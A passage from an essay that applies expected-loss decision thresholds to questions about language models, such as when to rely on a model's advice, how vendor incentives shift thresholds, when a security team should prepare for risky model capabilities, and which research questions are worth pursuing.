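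*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

This is the rule behind the court's 91% threshold for convicting a prisoner. Suppose that *p* is 0.6. If wrongly accepting the world model is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.75 and we should act as if there were no world model. If wrongly rejecting it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25 and we should act as if there were one, even though the evidence and *p* are the same.

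The consequences of a mistake should affect only the threshold. Someone who lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 "to be safe" and then also demands a high threshold has counted the same danger twice. Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction in reply to critics who point out that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They agree that it can be right to act on weak evidence, but they don't think it is right to describe that evidence as strong.

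The rule can also be used to work out how much a test is worth. If *p* is 0.6, and the losses are 3 for wrongly accepting and 1 for wrongly rejecting, the better choice is to reject, with an expected loss of 0.6. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to 0.6. If *p* were 0.95, the better choice would be to accept, with an expected loss of 0.15, so the same test would be worth at most 0.15.

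A tourist who asks a language model for a pleasant walk loses little if the model's map is wrong, and might lose as much by ignoring good advice. If those losses are equal, the threshold for relying on the model is 0.5. An ambulance service might judge wrong reliance to be nineteen times as bad as doing without the model, which raises the threshold to 0.95. For ordinary trips, the service would do better to test a sample of routes, as Ludwig and colleagues advise, than to speculate about how the model works inside. Whether the model has a map matters more in situations the sample doesn't cover, such as a flood that closes half the bridges.

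The company that sells the model may face different losses from those of its customers. Suppose that wrongly relying on the model causes a total loss of 3, and wrongly doing without it causes a total loss of 1. If the company bears only a third of the first loss but all of the second, its threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.75. At a probability of 0.6, it would recommend the model even though the total expected loss is lower without it. Customers therefore have good reason to ask the company for evidence, especially since it can edit the model's activations and they usually can't.

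Suppose a security team wants to forecast whether a new model could find its way around an unfamiliar computer network. If unnecessary precautions would take a week and repairing the damage from an attack would take ten weeks, the team should prepare when the probability that the model has this ability is above 1/11, or about 9%. That probability can be higher than the probability that the model has a world model, because a collection of heuristics might be enough. Kreinin's forecast that language models would never manage large code bases on their own was wrong because it tied that ability too closely to having a world model.

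A forecaster whose only aim is accuracy shouldn't use a default. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.6, the forecast should be 0.6. Under a common scoring rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), that forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24. Raising the forecast to 0.9 as a precaution would increase the expected penalty to 0.33.

**Choosing research questions.** Here "accepting" a hypothesis means only judging it worth investigating. If a fruitless search for a world model would waste one month, and overlooking a real one would set a team back nine months, the search is worthwhile whenever the probability that a world model exists is above 0.1. A search for a patchwork may be just as worthwhile, and both kinds of search succeeded with Othello-GPT. Different teams can start from opposite assumptions.
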